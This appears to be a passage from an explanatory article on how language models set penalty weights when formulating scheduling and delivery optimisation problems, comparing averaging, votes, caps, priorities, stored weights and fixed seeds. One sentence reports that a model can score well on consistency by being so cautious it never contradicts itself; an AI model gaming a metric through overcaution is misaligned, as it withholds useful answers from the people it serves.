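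LISTEN-U did well when a weighted sum could easily pick out the person's favourites. To measure this, Jovine and colleagues drew 10,000 random sets of weights and counted how often the top-scoring option was on the person's ranked list. The share was 33.6% for one of the flight searches but 0.15% for the exam timetables. The random weights could be negative and so reward exam clashes, so a low share doesn't prove that sensible weights would fail. When they removed strict requirements, such as a fixed budget, from the headphone request, the share rose from 5.5% to 24.4% and LISTEN-U did significantly better. This suggests that strict requirements should be hard constraints, which no weight can override.

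In both methods, the person gives no further input after the initial description. A revision can therefore correct weights that contradict the description, but it can't add a preference that the description leaves out. If the penalty starts at $30 and five orders are late, the language model may raise the penalty in one run and leave it alone in another, and both choices are consistent with the delivery request.

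Even detailed priorities can leave much of a ranking undetermined. Jovine and colleagues gave a person's written priorities to other people and asked them to rank the options. They had only four such rankings to compare, but many of the first choices were missing from the original person's list.

### Averages and votes

If nobody is available to answer questions, the company could combine its runs. The results depend on how it does this, and on whether it includes the run with a $500 penalty:

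| Method | All ten runs | Without the $500 run |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | $103, plan C | $59, plan C |
| Geometric mean | $64, plan C | $51, plan C |
| Median | $52.50, plan C | $45, plan B |
| Vote over plans | Plan B, with 5 of 10 | Plan B, with 5 of 9 |

All three averages of the ten penalties select plan C, while the vote selects plan B. Plan B leads the vote partly because the high penalties are split between plans C and D. In the run with a $500 penalty, D ranks first but C ranks above B, so a vote between only B and C is a tie.

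The median's support for plan C is just as weak. With ten runs, the median is by convention halfway between the fifth- and sixth-lowest penalties, here $45 and $60. That gives $52.50, just above the $50 breakpoint. An eleventh run with a penalty of $40 would lower the median to $45 and change the choice to plan B.

Averaging reduces random variation. The logarithms of the ten penalties have a standard deviation of 0.89, so the geometric mean of ten runs typically differs from its long-run value by a factor of about 1.3. A second batch of ten could easily have a geometric mean below $50. If the long-run value is $64, the company would need about 50 runs before the distance to the $50 breakpoint was twice the standard error. Runs that forbid late orders or put lateness first have no penalty to average, though they can be counted in a vote.

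Even then, agreement between runs would be evidence that the result is repeatable, not that it is correct. In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) propose training language models to respond consistently to related inputs. They acknowledge the similar problem that a model can score well on consistency while giving unhelpful answers, for example by being so cautious that it never contradicts itself.

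Averaging makes more sense if the request includes data such as last year's refunds and lost customers. The model can then use that data in each run to estimate the cost of a late order, and the average will probably be better than a single estimate.

### Caps and priorities

A company that can't put a price on late orders may still know how many it can tolerate. It can then minimise cost subject to a cap on late orders, and it needs no penalty:

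| Late orders allowed | Plan | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | D | $1600 |
| 2 or 3 | C | $1250 |
| 4 | E | $1200 |
| 5 to 9 | B | $1100 |
| 10 or more | A | $1000 |

The table includes plan E, which no weighted sum selects. A cap is also easier to discuss than a weight, because anyone at the company can count late orders.

Setting a cap still requires a judgement about the trade-off. If the company allows two late orders instead of five, it pays $150 to avoid three, just as it would with a penalty between $50 and $175. If the request doesn't specify a cap, the language model has to invent one. Two runs that allow two and five late orders differ as much as runs with penalties of $100 and $30.

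A cap doesn't reward plans that do better than the limit. With a cap of four, the company gets plan E, although plan C would prevent two more late orders for only $50. A manager can notice this in the full table, but not when picking the cap in advance. On a bad day, a fixed cap can also become very expensive or impossible to meet. In one of the school conversations, the assistant reported that the average change in start times couldn't go below 16 minutes if one school started at 9:30. It offered to relax the limit or try an earlier start, and left the choice to the principal.

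A lexicographic order also avoids numerical weights, but somebody has to decide which goal comes first. If lateness comes first, the company gets plan D. It could relax this priority by accepting up to two more late orders than the minimum and then choosing the cheapest plan, which is C. If it accepted up to five more, it would get plan B, so somebody also has to choose the size of this allowance.

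### Weights stored outside the code

A company that has agreed on a penalty can keep the language model from changing it by using placeholders for the weights, as Goel and colleagues did in their second nurse-scheduling experiment. Ordinary software then fills in the approved numbers.

Planning software already lets users set weights separately from the code. Timefold's *Constraint weights*, a guide for developers, explains how to name each constraint, give it a default weight in the code, and replace that weight before solving. A weight of zero switches the constraint off. The guide warns that choosing weights often involves negotiation between people with different priorities, and that managers will need several attempts. It recommends giving them a screen where they can adjust the weights and see the resulting plan.

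The stored number has to match the formulation that uses it. Suppose the company approves a penalty of $60 per late order, but one run of the language model applies it to each minute of lateness. The company would then pay up to $900 to prevent one order from arriving 15 minutes late. If another run rescales both goals by their ranges and gives cost a weight of one, the stored 60 amounts to $3,600 per late order and selects plan D. The approved list should therefore include the unit and exact definition of each quantity as well as the weight.

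The constraint names in the code also have to match the names stored with the approved weights. Timefold advises developers to define each name once and reuse it, which prevents typing errors. But a language model that writes new code every time might call the same constraint "late orders" in one run and "tardiness" in the next. If the software can't find a stored weight for "tardiness", it might use the invented weight in the code. The company can prevent this by refusing to solve any formulation with a weight that isn't on the approved list. SAILOR's method of marking each number as known or guessed could help with this check.

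Storing the weights doesn't determine what they should be, and an approved penalty can become out of date. If the company raises its refund for late orders from $15 to $40, it needs to review the penalty. But it then has one number to review and a person responsible for it, instead of a new number in every run.

### Fixed seeds and temperatures

Fixing the seed or setting the temperature to zero takes the least effort, but it doesn't supply the missing judgement about what the weight should be. If the delivery company's ten runs came from ten seeds, fixing one seed would have given the company a single penalty between $25 and $500, with no sign that other seeds gave different penalties.

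Even with a fixed seed, the penalty can change, because the seed controls only the random draws. If a planner adds a comma to the request or the company switches to a newer model, the same draws can produce a different penalty. A company that wants the same penalty every day can instead save one formulation and load new orders into it each morning. The penalty then stays at $30 until somebody changes it, and a manager who asks why five orders were late can find the penalty in the saved file.
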